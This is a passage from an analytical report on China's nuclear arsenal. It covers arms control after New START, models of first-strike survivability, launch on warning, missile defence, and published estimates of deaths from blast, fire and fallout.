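Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at FAS, had already rejected Trump's version. "By no calculation can they be considered having parity with us", he said in Axios' *Trump muddles nuke-testing message*. He also doubted that China would match the United States any time soon. Kristensen and Korda expect China's stockpile to remain much smaller than those of the other two. Zhang goes further and writes of "the impossibility of parity".

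China could eventually build 3,700 warheads if it added reactors and enrichment plants, but it is reasonable to call this impossible within the next five years. At 3 kg of plutonium each, the warheads would need about 11 tonnes, some 8 tonnes more than China is thought to have. The two reactors at Xiapu would take about 25 years to make up the shortfall, even if China used all of their plutonium for weapons.

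American officials may use "peer" more loosely, to mean that China's force is large enough that US planners have to treat China as they treat Russia. *Understanding the Two Nuclear Peer Debate* (Mount, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Pentagon's forecast of 1,500 Chinese warheads transformed the American discussion of nuclear policy. The question became whether the United States needs more weapons to deter two major nuclear powers at once. Someone could argue that China will be a peer in this sense with 1,000 warheads, or even that it already is one. That is a judgement about strategy, which counting warheads can't confirm or refute, and it doesn't imply that the Chinese and American arsenals will be the same size.

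### What ended with New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and also limited missiles and bombers. Under the treaty, each bomber counted as one warhead and non-strategic weapons did not count, so Kristensen and Korda's figure of 1,770 deployed American warheads does not imply a violation. They estimate that Russia had about 1,596 warheads on missiles alone, slightly over the cap, but the estimate is too rough to show that Russia exceeded it.

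The treaty did not limit stored warheads, so it did not cap either country's stockpile. It also did not cover any of China's weapons or Russia's non-strategic weapons, which number up to 2,000 according to the Star Tribune. Yeaw called the omission of China perhaps the treaty's greatest flaw.

The United States and Russia can now deploy more warheads without making any. The United States has 400 ICBMs with one warhead each and another 400 warheads in storage for them. It also has about 970 warheads on submarines and about 925 more in storage. The stored warheads total about 1,325, more than twice China's entire arsenal. Russia could add about 424 stored warheads to its missiles. Both countries also have several hundred bomber weapons in storage. Deploying the stored weapons would increase the number each country could fire at short notice, but it wouldn't change the size of either stockpile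 or the six-to-one comparison with China.

When the treaty ended, outside analysts also lost the declarations they had relied on, in which the two governments reported how many strategic warheads and launchers they had deployed. This information had already become scarcer because Russia had been violating the treaty since 2023 (Hudson Institute, 2026). Kristensen and Korda still assume that Russian deployments are close to the last reported numbers. That assumption will become weaker each year, and estimates of Russia's arsenal may come to depend on satellite images and American intelligence statements, much as estimates of China's do.

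So far there is little sign of a rush to deploy more weapons. President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, and Trump declined, saying he wanted a new and better treaty. But the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, promised to hold force levels steady for as long as the United States did. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. Yeaw said he knew of no private understanding between the two sides. Schneider, who wants a larger American force, complained in July that the United States had done nothing to increase its deployed weapons.

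SIPRI nevertheless expects Russia and the United States to deploy more nuclear weapons in the coming years. Russia would mainly put more warheads on each missile. The United States could do the same, return empty launchers to service, or add non-strategic weapons. American supporters of these steps cite China's build-up as the reason. If they succeed, a larger Chinese arsenal could lead to a larger deployed American one, which would raise the number China would have to match. Two days before New START expired, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate about having to deal with China's build-up and a rapid Russian one at the same time.

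Talks on new limits have barely started. Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any negotiation. Xi did not repeat that condition in his published remarks, but it is too early to conclude that he has dropped it. AP pointed out that China has less reason than the other two to accept a limit because its arsenal is so much smaller.

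Trump told Fox News that morning that China had offered to stop building if the United States would give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If he described the offer accurately and the cut came from the stockpile, the deal would leave the United States with 1,700 warheads, nearly three times as many as China has.

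## How many Chinese warheads could be used in a war

A simple estimate of how many Chinese warheads would reach their targets in a war multiplies four numbers:

warheads available × share that survive a first strike × share that work × share that get past defences

If 20 percent of China's 409 ICBM warheads survived an American first strike and 80 percent of those worked, about 65 would reach their targets if missile defences stopped none (409 × 0.2 × 0.8). These percentages are illustrative. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

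| Change | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|
| Starting values | 65 |
| 5 percent survive | 16 |
| All survive, because China fires first | 327 |
| 60 percent work | 49 |
| 95 percent work | 78 |
| Defences stop half | 33 |
| No warheads for the new silos (259 in all) | 41 |

The survival rate affects the estimate most because its plausible range is so wide. Raising it from 5 to 100 percent multiplies the number of warheads that arrive by twenty, while leaving out the uncertain silo warheads lowers that number by only a little over a third.

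### Models of an American first strike

A *counterforce strike* is an attack on an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that such a strike could destroy China's entire long-range force, even if China had put it on alert. That force was then 18 ICBMs in fixed silos, with one warhead each. China kept the warheads in storage and the missiles unfuelled, fuelling took about two hours, and China had no advanced early-warning system. Lieber and Press ran a computer model of a first strike on Russia, but based their conclusion about China on how few missiles it had and how slowly it could launch them.

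In the exchange of letters that followed, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), Tom Sauer replied that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter an attack. He also predicted, incorrectly, that China would not make a serious effort to close the gap, because it did not feel directly threatened.

By 2015 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, 20 in silos and 25 on trucks. Glaser and Fetter (2016) calculated that 40 Minuteman or 10 Trident missiles would have a 55 to 95 percent chance of destroying every missile in the silos, and would almost certainly leave no more than two intact. They assumed that American intelligence had found all the silos, which they thought highly likely.

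Mobile missiles were a much harder target. If the United States knew where the 25 launchers were, it might need only 25 weapons to destroy them while they were parked, or 100 to 300 while they were driving along roads. But they are hard to find. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces flew roughly 1,000 sorties over six weeks searching for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, with no confirmed kills. China is far larger and better defended than Iraq, although its launchers are bigger and travel with support vehicles. Radar satellites that could track them would cost at least $100 billion, and cheaper imaging satellites work only by day and in clear weather. Glaser and Fetter concluded that most of the mobile missiles would probably survive if China armed and dispersed them early in a crisis, could launch them from unprepared sites, and hid them well.

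*Living with Uncertainty*, by the Chinese scholar Wu (2020), reached a gloomier result for China. It modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found China's ability to retaliate "far from assured" in all three cases. China apparently accepted this for decades. Wu's earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, described the Chinese approach as "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker can't be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. China also put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival, according to *Merits of Uncertainty*, a Belfer Center seminar summary.

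These studies describe forces of at most a few dozen long-range missiles, while China now has launchers for 475. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a newer study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, includes the silo fields. It applies Wu's method to China's forces in 2025 and to a hypothetical larger force in 2035. It finds that no silo missiles would survive an attack today, and at most two or three would in 2035, even if China had filled the fields by then and kept half of its ICBMs armed in peacetime. Few mobile missiles would survive an attack in peacetime, when they sit in known garrisons. If China's forces were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads.

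Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each come to about 17 equivalent megatons. Glaser and Fetter tried to define how much retaliation would make a first strike pointless as a way of limiting damage to the United States. Their range runs from ten medium-yield warheads on ten cities to 40 equivalent megatons. Thirty warheads would be well above the lower end but less than half the upper end. They add that deterring an attack takes much less, since there is almost nothing American leaders would do if they expected to lose even one city as a result.

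The CSIS result depends heavily on how often American sensors would find a mobile launcher, which nobody can test in peacetime. CSIS argues that recent wars are a better guide than the Scud hunt. Israel says it destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of Iran's force, in Operation Rising Lion, after years of intelligence work that included smuggling drones into the country. That is impressive against conventional missiles, but an attacker that left two thirds of China's mobile ICBMs intact would face a devastating reply. CSIS says the United States could not count on controlling the air over China and calls damage limitation a very difficult mission. Kristensen and colleagues go further and think no attacker could prevent China from retaliating with at least some of its missiles.

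### What the new forces change

If so few silo missiles would survive, the silos may mainly serve to use up American warheads. Glaser and Fetter assign 40 Minuteman missiles to 20 silos, or two warheads per silo. At that rate, attacking all 343 silos in the current force table would take 686 warheads. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on its missiles, and CSIS assumes it would have to keep half of its deployed weapons in reserve against Russia. The other half would be just about enough for the silos, with none left for mobile launchers. Empty silos would also draw warheads unless American intelligence could identify them.

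The United States could load more warheads now that New START has expired. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, advocates of a larger deployed arsenal want it partly to threaten China's new silos. Kristensen and colleagues note that the silo fields are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An American president would therefore probably have to use nuclear weapons to attack them, which is a much bigger decision than ordering a conventional strike.

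China's mobile force has grown too, from the 25 launchers in Glaser and Fetter's study to about 132. These launchers are more likely to survive than the silos, and they carry an estimated 188 warheads.

The submarines are harder to assess. In 2016 a Chinese submarine had to sail for almost two weeks before its JL-2 missiles could reach the continental United States, and it was about as noisy as a Soviet submarine of the 1970s. The longer-range JL-3 lets submarines fire from much closer to home. Glaser and Fetter calculated that a missile fired from the Yellow Sea, which China could defend, would need a range of 10,000 km to reach the American west coast and 12,000 km to reach the east coast. CSIS thinks the JL-3 still can't hit most of the United States from protected waters. If the JL-3 does have the range, even one surviving submarine with 12 missiles would deliver about ten warheads at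 80 percent reliability.

### Storage, alert levels and launch on warning

China stores warheads at regional sites and a central one in the Qinling mountains. Specialised units would have to take most of these warheads by road and rail to the missile brigades before China could use them. China says its forces are normally at a "moderate level of alert", which the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, would raise if China faced a nuclear threat.

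Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages, from everyday readiness to the order to fire. In the second, third and fourth stages, bases speed up their preparations, go to maximum readiness, and give designated commanders authority to launch once a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order sets the timing and sends mobile units to their launch sites.

This system would probably work if a war built up slowly, as Kristensen and colleagues expect, but the period when warheads were being moved to the missiles would be dangerous. Glaser and Fetter think that American intelligence could recognise the warhead convoys and that attacks on tunnels and bridges could stop them from reaching the missiles. If Chinese leaders waited to move the warheads, they might lose them in storage, but moving them early could look like preparation for an attack.

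China would avoid some of these losses by *launching on warning*, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before the first warheads land. The Pentagon thinks China is working towards this and says Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an ICBM within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, as Korda reports. Ground-based radars could then confirm the warning. An American ICBM takes roughly half an hour to reach China, so Chinese leaders might have 20 minutes or more to decide and launch. They would have less time if the missiles came from a nearby submarine. China may also still have few early-warning satellites. The Pentagon credited it with five in early 2025, while CSIS counts only three in orbit.

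Chinese troops seem to be practising how to launch missiles before an enemy strike lands. In a November 2021 exercise, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. Units usually evacuate, but the commander ordered an immediate launch. The Chinese report did not specify whether the unit had nuclear missiles. In December 2024 China also launched several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre. Kristensen and colleagues don't treat this kind of evidence as proof of a new policy, because an army that planned to disperse and fire quickly after an attack would train in much the same way. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026), from the Center for Global Security Research at an American weapons laboratory, describes the shift as likely but leaves open how much authority China would delegate and how it would verify a warning.

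The next table roughly shows how much timing matters. It uses the estimated number of warheads for each type of ICBM and assumes 80 percent reliability and no missile defences.

| Situation | Calculation | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise attack in peacetime; 34 warheads mounted, 20% survive | 34 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 5 |
| Attack in a crisis; all silos lost, 20% of mobile warheads survive | 188 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 30 |
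| The same, but half of the mobile warheads survive | 188 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 75 |
| China launches the 150 warheads in the new silos on warning; 20% of mobile warheads survive | (150 + 38) × 0.8 | 150 |
| China fires all its ICBMs first | 409 × 0.8 | 327 |

The same stockpile could deliver about five warheads or more than 300. Launch on warning makes a particularly large difference, since it would turn the silos from the most vulnerable part of the force into the part that gets off the ground. It would work only if China had already put warheads on those missiles. (The fourth row leaves out the older DF-5s, which burn liquid fuel and take too long to prepare.)

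None of the rows includes the roughly 100 warheads for DF-26 missiles. Glaser and Fetter thought China's regional mobile missiles would have been much harder to destroy than its old ICBMs, so a strike that protected American cities fairly well might do little to protect Guam or Japan.

Specialists disagree about whether launch on warning fits China's no-first-use pledge. Kristensen and Korda argue that it does because the other side would have attacked first, although Chinese officials have publicly rejected launch on warning as incompatible with the pledge. Cunningham and Fravel list it among first-use postures in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015). Both views are defensible, because a launch on a correct warning would be retaliation, but if the warning were false, China would have started a nuclear war.

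### Silo lids and purged commanders

Some of China's missiles might not have worked even if no one had attacked them. In January 2024 Bloomberg reported an American intelligence finding that corruption had left silos with lids that would not open properly. The Pentagon thinks China has probably since fixed the silos and made its force more ready than before.

The fault in the silo lids shows how an average reliability of 80 percent can be misleading. If missiles fail independently, one because of its guidance system and another because of its engine, about 80 out of 100 will work, but a bad batch of lids could disable a whole field at once. A Chinese planner who had just learned about the lids might reasonably have wondered what else was wrong. American planners could not have relied on the fault either, since they didn't know when China would repair it.

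The purges have disrupted the chain of command. In July 2023 China removed the commander and the political commissar of the Rocket Force and replaced them with generals from the navy and the air force. The defence minister, who would have approved purchases of nuclear weapons, lost his post that October. The Pentagon says the investigations, which have removed dozens of senior officers across the armed forces, very likely risk short-term disruption. The purges could affect warhead storage for longer, because launch on warning requires Chinese leaders to trust officers with armed missiles in peacetime.

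### American missile defence

Missile defence matters most after a successful first strike, because a fixed number of interceptors stops a larger share of a smaller attack. A defence that could stop 25 warheads would stop most of a retaliatory strike of 30, but only a sixth of one of 150. Chinese analysts have long worried about this combination. Li Bin and Nie Hongyi argued that a massive first strike backed by interceptors could make Chinese leaders doubt their ability to retaliate (summarised in Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009). Wu (2015) wrote that even a small American defence could neutralise a force as small as China's was then. He acknowledged doubts about whether the existing system could tell warheads from decoys, but said China also worried about future systems, because the United States would not accept limits on them.

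Under American policy, the present missile defence system is not meant to stop Chinese missiles. But the United States is planning a much larger one, called Golden Dome, which China has denounced as a bid for "absolute security". CSIS notes that an attack of 30 warheads is small enough that advocates of better homeland defences want future systems to stop it.

China could respond by building more warheads. If 20 percent of its warheads survived and 80 percent of those worked, only 16 of every 100 would arrive. China would then need about 156 extra warheads to make up for 25 interceptions, or about six for each one. Decoys would be much cheaper, and Li and Nie thought low-cost countermeasures could protect China's ability to retaliate. Hiding launchers better would also reduce the number of extra warheads needed.

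Another response is to go around the defences. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that flew around the world, about 40,000 km in more than 100 minutes, and released a manoeuvrable glider that came close to its target. Such a *fractional orbital bombardment system* puts a warhead into a partial orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that these weapons could evade American defences by flying very low, but that each missile would carry a much smaller payload. They could also threaten American command centres with very little warning if China disguised the launch as a satellite's. According to the paper, that is plausible only if China already believed an American nuclear strike was likely, and the technology is not a game-changing advance.

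### Why China is building up

Zhang thinks China mainly wants to be able to strike back despite American missiles and missile defences. He argues that its leaders have always built the force around whichever country they saw as the main threat. A 1965 plan included missiles for both Soviet and American targets. After border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969, China rushed to produce warheads for the DF-3, a missile that could reach Soviet cities, before the warhead had its proof test.

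Several American scholars held a similar view before anyone found the silos. Cunningham and Fravel warned in 2015 that new American weapons could strongly pressure China to expand its force or change its posture. Talmadge (2019), in *China and Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that China's modernisation seemed largely aimed at helping its nuclear forces survive an attack. The 2015 warning deserves some weight because it came about five years before silo construction began in the desert.

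Many American officials think China is expanding its arsenal to gain more options for using it. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in 2021 that China could already carry out "any plausible nuclear employment strategy" in its region and would soon be able to do so at intercontinental range. He added that it did not matter why China was building. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review said the larger arsenal could give China new ways to use nuclear weapons for coercion, including to support military provocations against American allies.

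CSIS expects an attack to destroy almost all of China's silos, so survivability does not explain well why China built them. The silos make more sense if China plans to launch on warning or wants to make an attacker use up warheads. They were also quick to build, and CSIS suggests that China may be using numbers to make up for weaknesses that take longer to fix, such as noisy submarines. But missiles that can launch quickly in retaliation could also launch quickly in a first strike, so the silos are consistent with either purpose.

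The size of the arsenal is not much help either, because a sufficiently pessimistic Chinese planner could justify almost any number as the minimum for retaliation. If China wanted 100 warheads to reach their targets and 80 percent of those launched worked, it would need 250 if half of its warheads survived an attack, 625 if 20 percent did, and 2,500 if only 5 percent did.

The types of weapon are better evidence. Quieter submarines, more tunnels and wider dispersal of mobile launchers would mostly help China retaliate. Accurate regional missiles with yields below 10 kilotons, which the Pentagon thinks China is probably pursuing, would be more useful for a limited nuclear war. Even these could be defensive. The Center for Global Security Research thinks China may want such weapons to deter American use of similar ones and to act more freely in a conflict over Taiwan. Zhang notes that the Chinese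 military proposed tactical nuclear weapons after 1969 to deter a Soviet invasion. Exercises in which China practiced using a few low-yield weapons first would be stronger evidence for the American officials' view than the weapons themselves.

Zhang's view that survivability is China's main motive would be much less convincing if the United States accepted firm limits on missile defence and China kept building at the same pace. The United States is unlikely to accept such limits soon, because it is planning a larger defence.

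China may well have several motives for the build-up. Kristensen and Korda list Russian and Indian forces and national prestige among them, and *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) separates political reasons from technical ones. The two main explanations also overlap over Taiwan. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that China wants a secure force so that the United States can't coerce it over Taiwan. But if Chinese leaders no longer feared American nuclear threats, they might also feel freer to use conventional force against the island. Even a force built only for retaliation could have that effect.

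## Deaths from blast, fire and fallout

Between about five and more than 300 Chinese ICBM warheads might reach their targets, depending on how a war began. Researchers have modelled attacks on American cities, Chinese cities and Chinese missile silos to estimate how many people the explosions would kill. Some publish *casualties* (deaths plus injuries), which are often two or three times the number of deaths.

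### From an explosion to a death toll

A nuclear weapon that explodes in the air kills people through blast, heat and a brief burst of radiation. The blast knocks down buildings, and the heat burns people and starts fires. The burst of radiation matters less for large weapons, because its range grows very little with yield.

Estimates of deaths usually start from *overpressure*, the extra air pressure in the blast wave, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). A typical house collapses at about 5 psi, according to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Some analysts use the number of people in the area that would receive at least 5 psi as the number of deaths, assuming that as many people would survive inside that area as die outside it. More detailed models apply the death rate at each overpressure in Hiroshima to the places where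 a larger weapon would produce the same overpressure.

With this method, the deadly area grows with the yield to the power 2/3, as in the calculation of equivalent megatons. The area exposed to intense heat grows faster. Kristensen and colleagues compared a 4-megaton Chinese warhead with the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb in their 2006 study for the Federation of American Scientists and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. The warhead has 267 times the yield and would expose about 40 times as much area to blast pressure of 10 psi or more, but 218 times as much to strong heat. Estimates that scale deaths by heat are therefore much higher than those that scale them by blast.

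Fire is the main reason to think the blast method gives too few deaths. In Hiroshima, a mass fire developed about 20 minutes after the explosion and burned almost everything within 2 km. Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel (1986), in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*, considered fires with a radius of 8 to 15 km after a 1-megaton airburst. They assumed that half the people in the outer 2 km of the fire would die, and that everyone further in would die because they could not escape in time. This gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths as the blast method. No city has burned after a megaton explosion, so nobody can check which radius is right. The radius would depend on the weather and the buildings, and very strong concrete buildings could limit it.

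Death estimates also depend on the population map. In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007) used a map with cells of less than one square kilometre. When they tried an older, coarser map, the estimated deaths from a single explosion in China fell by 77 percent. They attributed the drop to the older map's low resolution and the growth of Chinese cities since it was made. Their preferred map was for 2003, so it is now out of date as well.

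### One 425-kiloton airburst

Suppose one 425-kiloton warhead explodes in the air above the centre of a city of 3.5 million people. The Nuclear Notebook lists that yield for most Chinese warheads. The city's population is spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 15 km, or about 5,000 people per square kilometre.

Toon and colleagues fitted a curve to the Hiroshima deaths. At a distance *r* from the point below the explosion, the share of people killed is

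e^(−r² / 2σ²), with σ = 1.15 km.

This gives a death rate of about 69 percent at 1 km, 22 percent at 2 km and 3 percent at 3 km. In an evenly populated city, total deaths equal the number of people living in an area of 2πσ². For the Hiroshima bomb, that area is 8.3 km², which gives about 42,000 deaths in this city.

The 425-kiloton warhead has 28.3 times the yield. The deaths depend on how the deadly area grows.

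| How the area grows | Multiplied by | Deaths | Share of the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like blast, with yield to the power 2/3 | 9.3 | 390,000 | 11% |
| Like heat, in proportion to yield | 28.3 | 1.1 million | 32% |

(The second figure is slightly less than 28.3 times the Hiroshima result because some of the affected area lies outside the city.)

The fire model of Daugherty and colleagues gives a similar spread. If the model's fire radii scale down with the cube root of yield, a 425-kiloton explosion would start a fire with a radius of 6 to 11 km and kill between 0.4 and 1.7 million people inside it.

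Cities are usually denser in the middle, so an explosion there would kill more people than these averages suggest, and one over the suburbs would kill fewer. A second warhead on the same spot would kill far fewer people than the first, because most of those it could kill would already be dead.

### Why deaths rise more slowly than warheads

An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible would hit the densest places first, so each additional warhead would kill fewer people than the one before. Toon and colleagues calculated the deaths from 50 airbursts of 15 kilotons on the most densely populated parts of several countries. For the United States, they found deaths at the *n*th target to be close to 208,940 − 43,044 × ln(*n*). The table uses this formula and the one they give for China.

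| Target | Deaths in the United States | Deaths in China |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 209,000 | 703,000 |
| 10th | 110,000 | 417,000 |
| 50th | 41,000 | 217,000 |
| *All 50* | *4.1 million* | *16.7 million* |

In the United States, the first ten explosions would kill about 1.4 million people and the last ten about 450,000. The same attack would kill four times as many people in China, because China has more large, dense urban areas. Toon and colleagues studied wars between new nuclear states, whose weapons would have much lower yields than most American and Chinese warheads, so their totals don't describe a war between China and the United States. The split in deaths between the two countries could well be just as uneven in such a war.

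*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) calculated that one American submarine with 144 warheads could cause 119 million casualties in Chinese cities, while 1,100 warheads would cause 287 million. The larger attack uses 7.6 times as many warheads but causes only 2.4 times as many casualties. Both figures assume 100-kiloton weapons and a deadly area that grows in proportion to yield. The scenario used the force levels of a 2002 treaty between the United States and Russia. Today 1,100 warheads would be more than 60 percent of those the United States has deployed.

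An attacker might choose military or industrial targets instead of the most crowded districts. Deaths might then rise less predictably with each warhead, but they would not necessarily be low. Daugherty and colleagues compared three attacks on the United States, each using about 100 one-megaton airbursts. One targeted city centres, another arms factories, and the third nuclear command posts and bases. Almost as many people lived around the factories as around the city centres. Even the attack on nuclear targets could kill more than 10 million people.

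### Chinese warheads on American cities

In their 2006 study, Kristensen and colleagues simulated a Chinese attack on 20 large American cities, including New York, Los Angeles and Washington. China then had an estimated 20 ICBMs that could reach the continental United States, each with one warhead of about 4 megatons. The researchers used a US government computer program and assumed that every warhead reached its target and exploded in the air. They also simulated attacks by the forces China might have by 2015, armed with 250-kiloton warheads.

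| Chinese warheads | Total yield | Deaths | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 4 megatons | 80 Mt | 16–26 million | 41 million |
| 20 of 250 kilotons | 5 Mt | 3–6 million | 12 million |
| 20 of 4 megatons and 55 of 250 kilotons | 94 Mt | – | Over 50 million |
| 100 of 250 kilotons | 25 Mt | – | 20–30 million |

Adding 55 smaller warheads to the original 20 would nearly quadruple the number of warheads but raise casualties by only about a quarter, because the largest cities would already be in ruins. Replacing the 20 large warheads with 100 small ones would reduce casualties by a quarter to a half. The number of warheads can therefore be a poor guide to how many people an arsenal could kill.

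The study's main scenario no longer matches China's force. Only 11 of China's ICBM warheads are now multi-megaton weapons carried one to a missile. The American population has also grown since 2006. The study's program extrapolated from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Kristensen and colleagues warned that fires from multi-megaton explosions might do more damage than the program calculated.

The 250-kiloton result is a better starting point for today's force. The last section roughly estimated that about 30 Chinese warheads would get through if the United States attacked China's forces during a crisis. A 425-kiloton warhead can destroy about 1.4 times the area of a 250-kiloton one, so 20 of them might kill 4 to 8 million people. The other ten, used on smaller cities, would bring the total to perhaps 5 to 10 million.

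If China fired all its ICBMs in a first strike, about 327 warheads might arrive. Toon, Robock and Turco modelled an attack on the United States with 1,000 Russian weapons of 100 kilotons each. They estimated that it would kill about 58 million people outright (20 percent of the population) and injure another 46 million (16 percent). The 327 Chinese warheads would have more total yield than those 1,000 weapons, and nearly as many equivalent megatons. If China aimed them at the densest areas, tens of millions of people could die. More than ten times as many warheads would arrive as in the crisis scenario, but deaths would probably rise by a smaller factor.

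### Plan A, for scale

For a war between larger arsenals, a common reference is *Plan A*, by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a simulated war between Russia and NATO. The researchers first made it for an exhibition in 2017 and later turned it into a four-minute video. It begins with a Russian nuclear warning shot and a single NATO strike in reply. Glaser (2022), in *Plan A*, gives the steps that follow:

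- Russia uses 300 warheads against NATO bases and troops, and NATO replies with about 180. There are 2.6 million casualties over several hours.
- The United States fires 600 warheads at Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia launches its own missiles on warning. This adds 3.4 million casualties in 45 minutes.
- Each side attacks the other's 30 largest cities and economic centres with 5 to 10 warheads apiece. This adds 85.3 million casualties in another 45 minutes.

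The total is 91.5 million casualties, including 34.1 million deaths. The attacks on cities cause 93 percent of the casualties and use 300 to 600 warheads altogether, no more than China has in its stockpile.

Princeton Alumni Weekly reported that the simulation's first large exchange killed 2.6 million people, but that number includes the injured. Glaser told the magazine that the simulation was neither a forecast nor the most likely course of a war.

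The researchers took their death rates from NUKEMAP, a public website that estimates the effects of nuclear explosions. Its creator, the historian Alex Wellerstein, says in *Frequently Asked Questions about the NUKEMAP* that its casualty equations leave out fire and fallout. The omission matters most for the attacks on nuclear forces. In the same presentation, Glaser cites an older NRDC estimate that fallout from an attack on just one Russian missile field, about 150 miles from Moscow, would kill several million people. Plan A estimates only 3.4 million casualties, most of them presumably injured rather than killed, from the attacks on all the nuclear forces of both sides.

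*How many people would be killed as a direct result*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 51 million direct deaths for a war between NATO and Russia, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 75 million. Plan A's figure of 34 million is near the bottom of that range, which is unsurprising because it excludes deaths from fire and fallout.

### How fallout kills

Blast and heat would cause relatively few deaths in an attack on missile silos in a desert. Most of the deaths would come from *fallout*, the radioactive particles that fall after an explosion. If a weapon explodes high enough, its radioactive debris is very fine and stays up for days or weeks, losing much of its radioactivity before it lands. If the fireball touches the ground, the debris mixes with soil and forms heavier particles, which can fall within hours. For a 455-kiloton weapon, Kristensen and colleagues put the dividing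 line at a height of 645 metres. An attacker would probably need to set off its weapons much lower than that to destroy hardened silos.

The dose rate from fallout falls roughly with time to the power −1.2. Seven hours after the explosion it is about a tenth of what it was after one hour, and after two days it is about a hundredth. People who stay inside a solid building for the first two days can therefore avoid much of the dose.

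One scenario in the 2006 study was an American attack on 20 DF-5 silos, with one 455-kiloton warhead used on each. The researchers did not know where the silos were, so they placed them near Luoning in Henan province, where China reportedly based the missiles. Fallout would have caused more than 98 percent of the casualties and would have been dangerous more than 1,000 km from the silos. The average result was 3.5 million dead and 7.7 million injured.

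That death toll may be too low even on the study's own assumptions. The study gives an average of 18 million casualties if everyone stayed outdoors, two thirds of them deaths (12 million), and 4.7 million if everyone stayed indoors, one fifth of them deaths (0.9 million). The midpoint is about 6.5 million deaths. The numbers are also out of date, because China now has many more silos, most of them elsewhere.

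### An attack on the new silo fields

Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, modelled an attack on the three desert silo fields. They counted 270 silos as of January 2022: 120 at Yumen, 68 at Hami and 82 at Ordos (which FAS calls Yulin). They wrote that American plans call for one or two warheads per silo, and they simulated two, or 540 in total. They assumed that each warhead exploded at or near the ground with a yield of 300 kilotons, half of it from fission, the process that produces most of the radioactive debris.

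Each explosion would raise a cloud more than 14 km high. About 80 percent of the radioactivity would start between 8 and 15 km up, where fast winds usually blow east, towards China's most crowded provinces. Philippe and Stepanov tracked the particles with a program from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, using the recorded weather for every day of 2021. They ran about 1,600 simulations with 300,000 particles each. For each day, they simulated one attack on all three fields and one on Ordos alone. The remaining runs covered ten attacks on Ordos within 24 hours, to see how much the fallout changed as the wind shifted.

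Philippe and Stepanov then added up the radiation dose over two weeks and compared it with a population map. A dose of 4.1 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, would kill half of the people who received it. They used the heights of Chinese buildings to estimate how much protection people would have indoors. On average, buildings would reduce the dose by a factor of about 3 in the countryside, 4.5 in suburbs and 9 in dense cities.

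| Deaths in China | Average over 2021 | Worst day |
|---|---|---|
| People take shelter | 4.6 million | 13.9 million |
| Nobody takes shelter | 17.9 million | 46.6 million |

The number of deaths would depend heavily on the weather on the day of the attack. With shelter, the standard deviation was 2.1 million deaths, and the worst day was three times as deadly as the average. The attack could also kill people in neighbouring countries. With shelter, the average was about 7,000 deaths in North Korea and 6,000 in South Korea, but on the worst days there were 427,000 and 230,000.

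Beijing is about 700 km east of Ordos, and in winter high-altitude winds typically blow from Ordos towards the city. Philippe and Stepanov concluded that about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die, even with enough warning to take shelter. That would happen only with an unfavourable wind, and the average death toll for the whole of China is less than half as high. People outdoors in parts of the city could receive more than 20 gray. Average suburban shelter would reduce 20 gray to 4.4, still slightly above the dose that kills half of those exposed. On other days, the wind would carry the fallout south of Beijing, towards Taiyuan and Zhengzhou, or as far as Nanjing and Shanghai.

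The death toll also depends on the weapons used. Depending on the warheads, the fission yield that produces the fallout could be 0.3 to 2.4 times what Philippe and Stepanov assumed. Newer American fuses can set off a warhead slightly above a silo, which would produce about half as much fallout on average. But a second warhead aimed at the same silo might still have to explode on the ground, because the first could have changed the surrounding terrain. Philippe and Stepanov also left out later cancer deaths and radiation from contaminated air, food and water.

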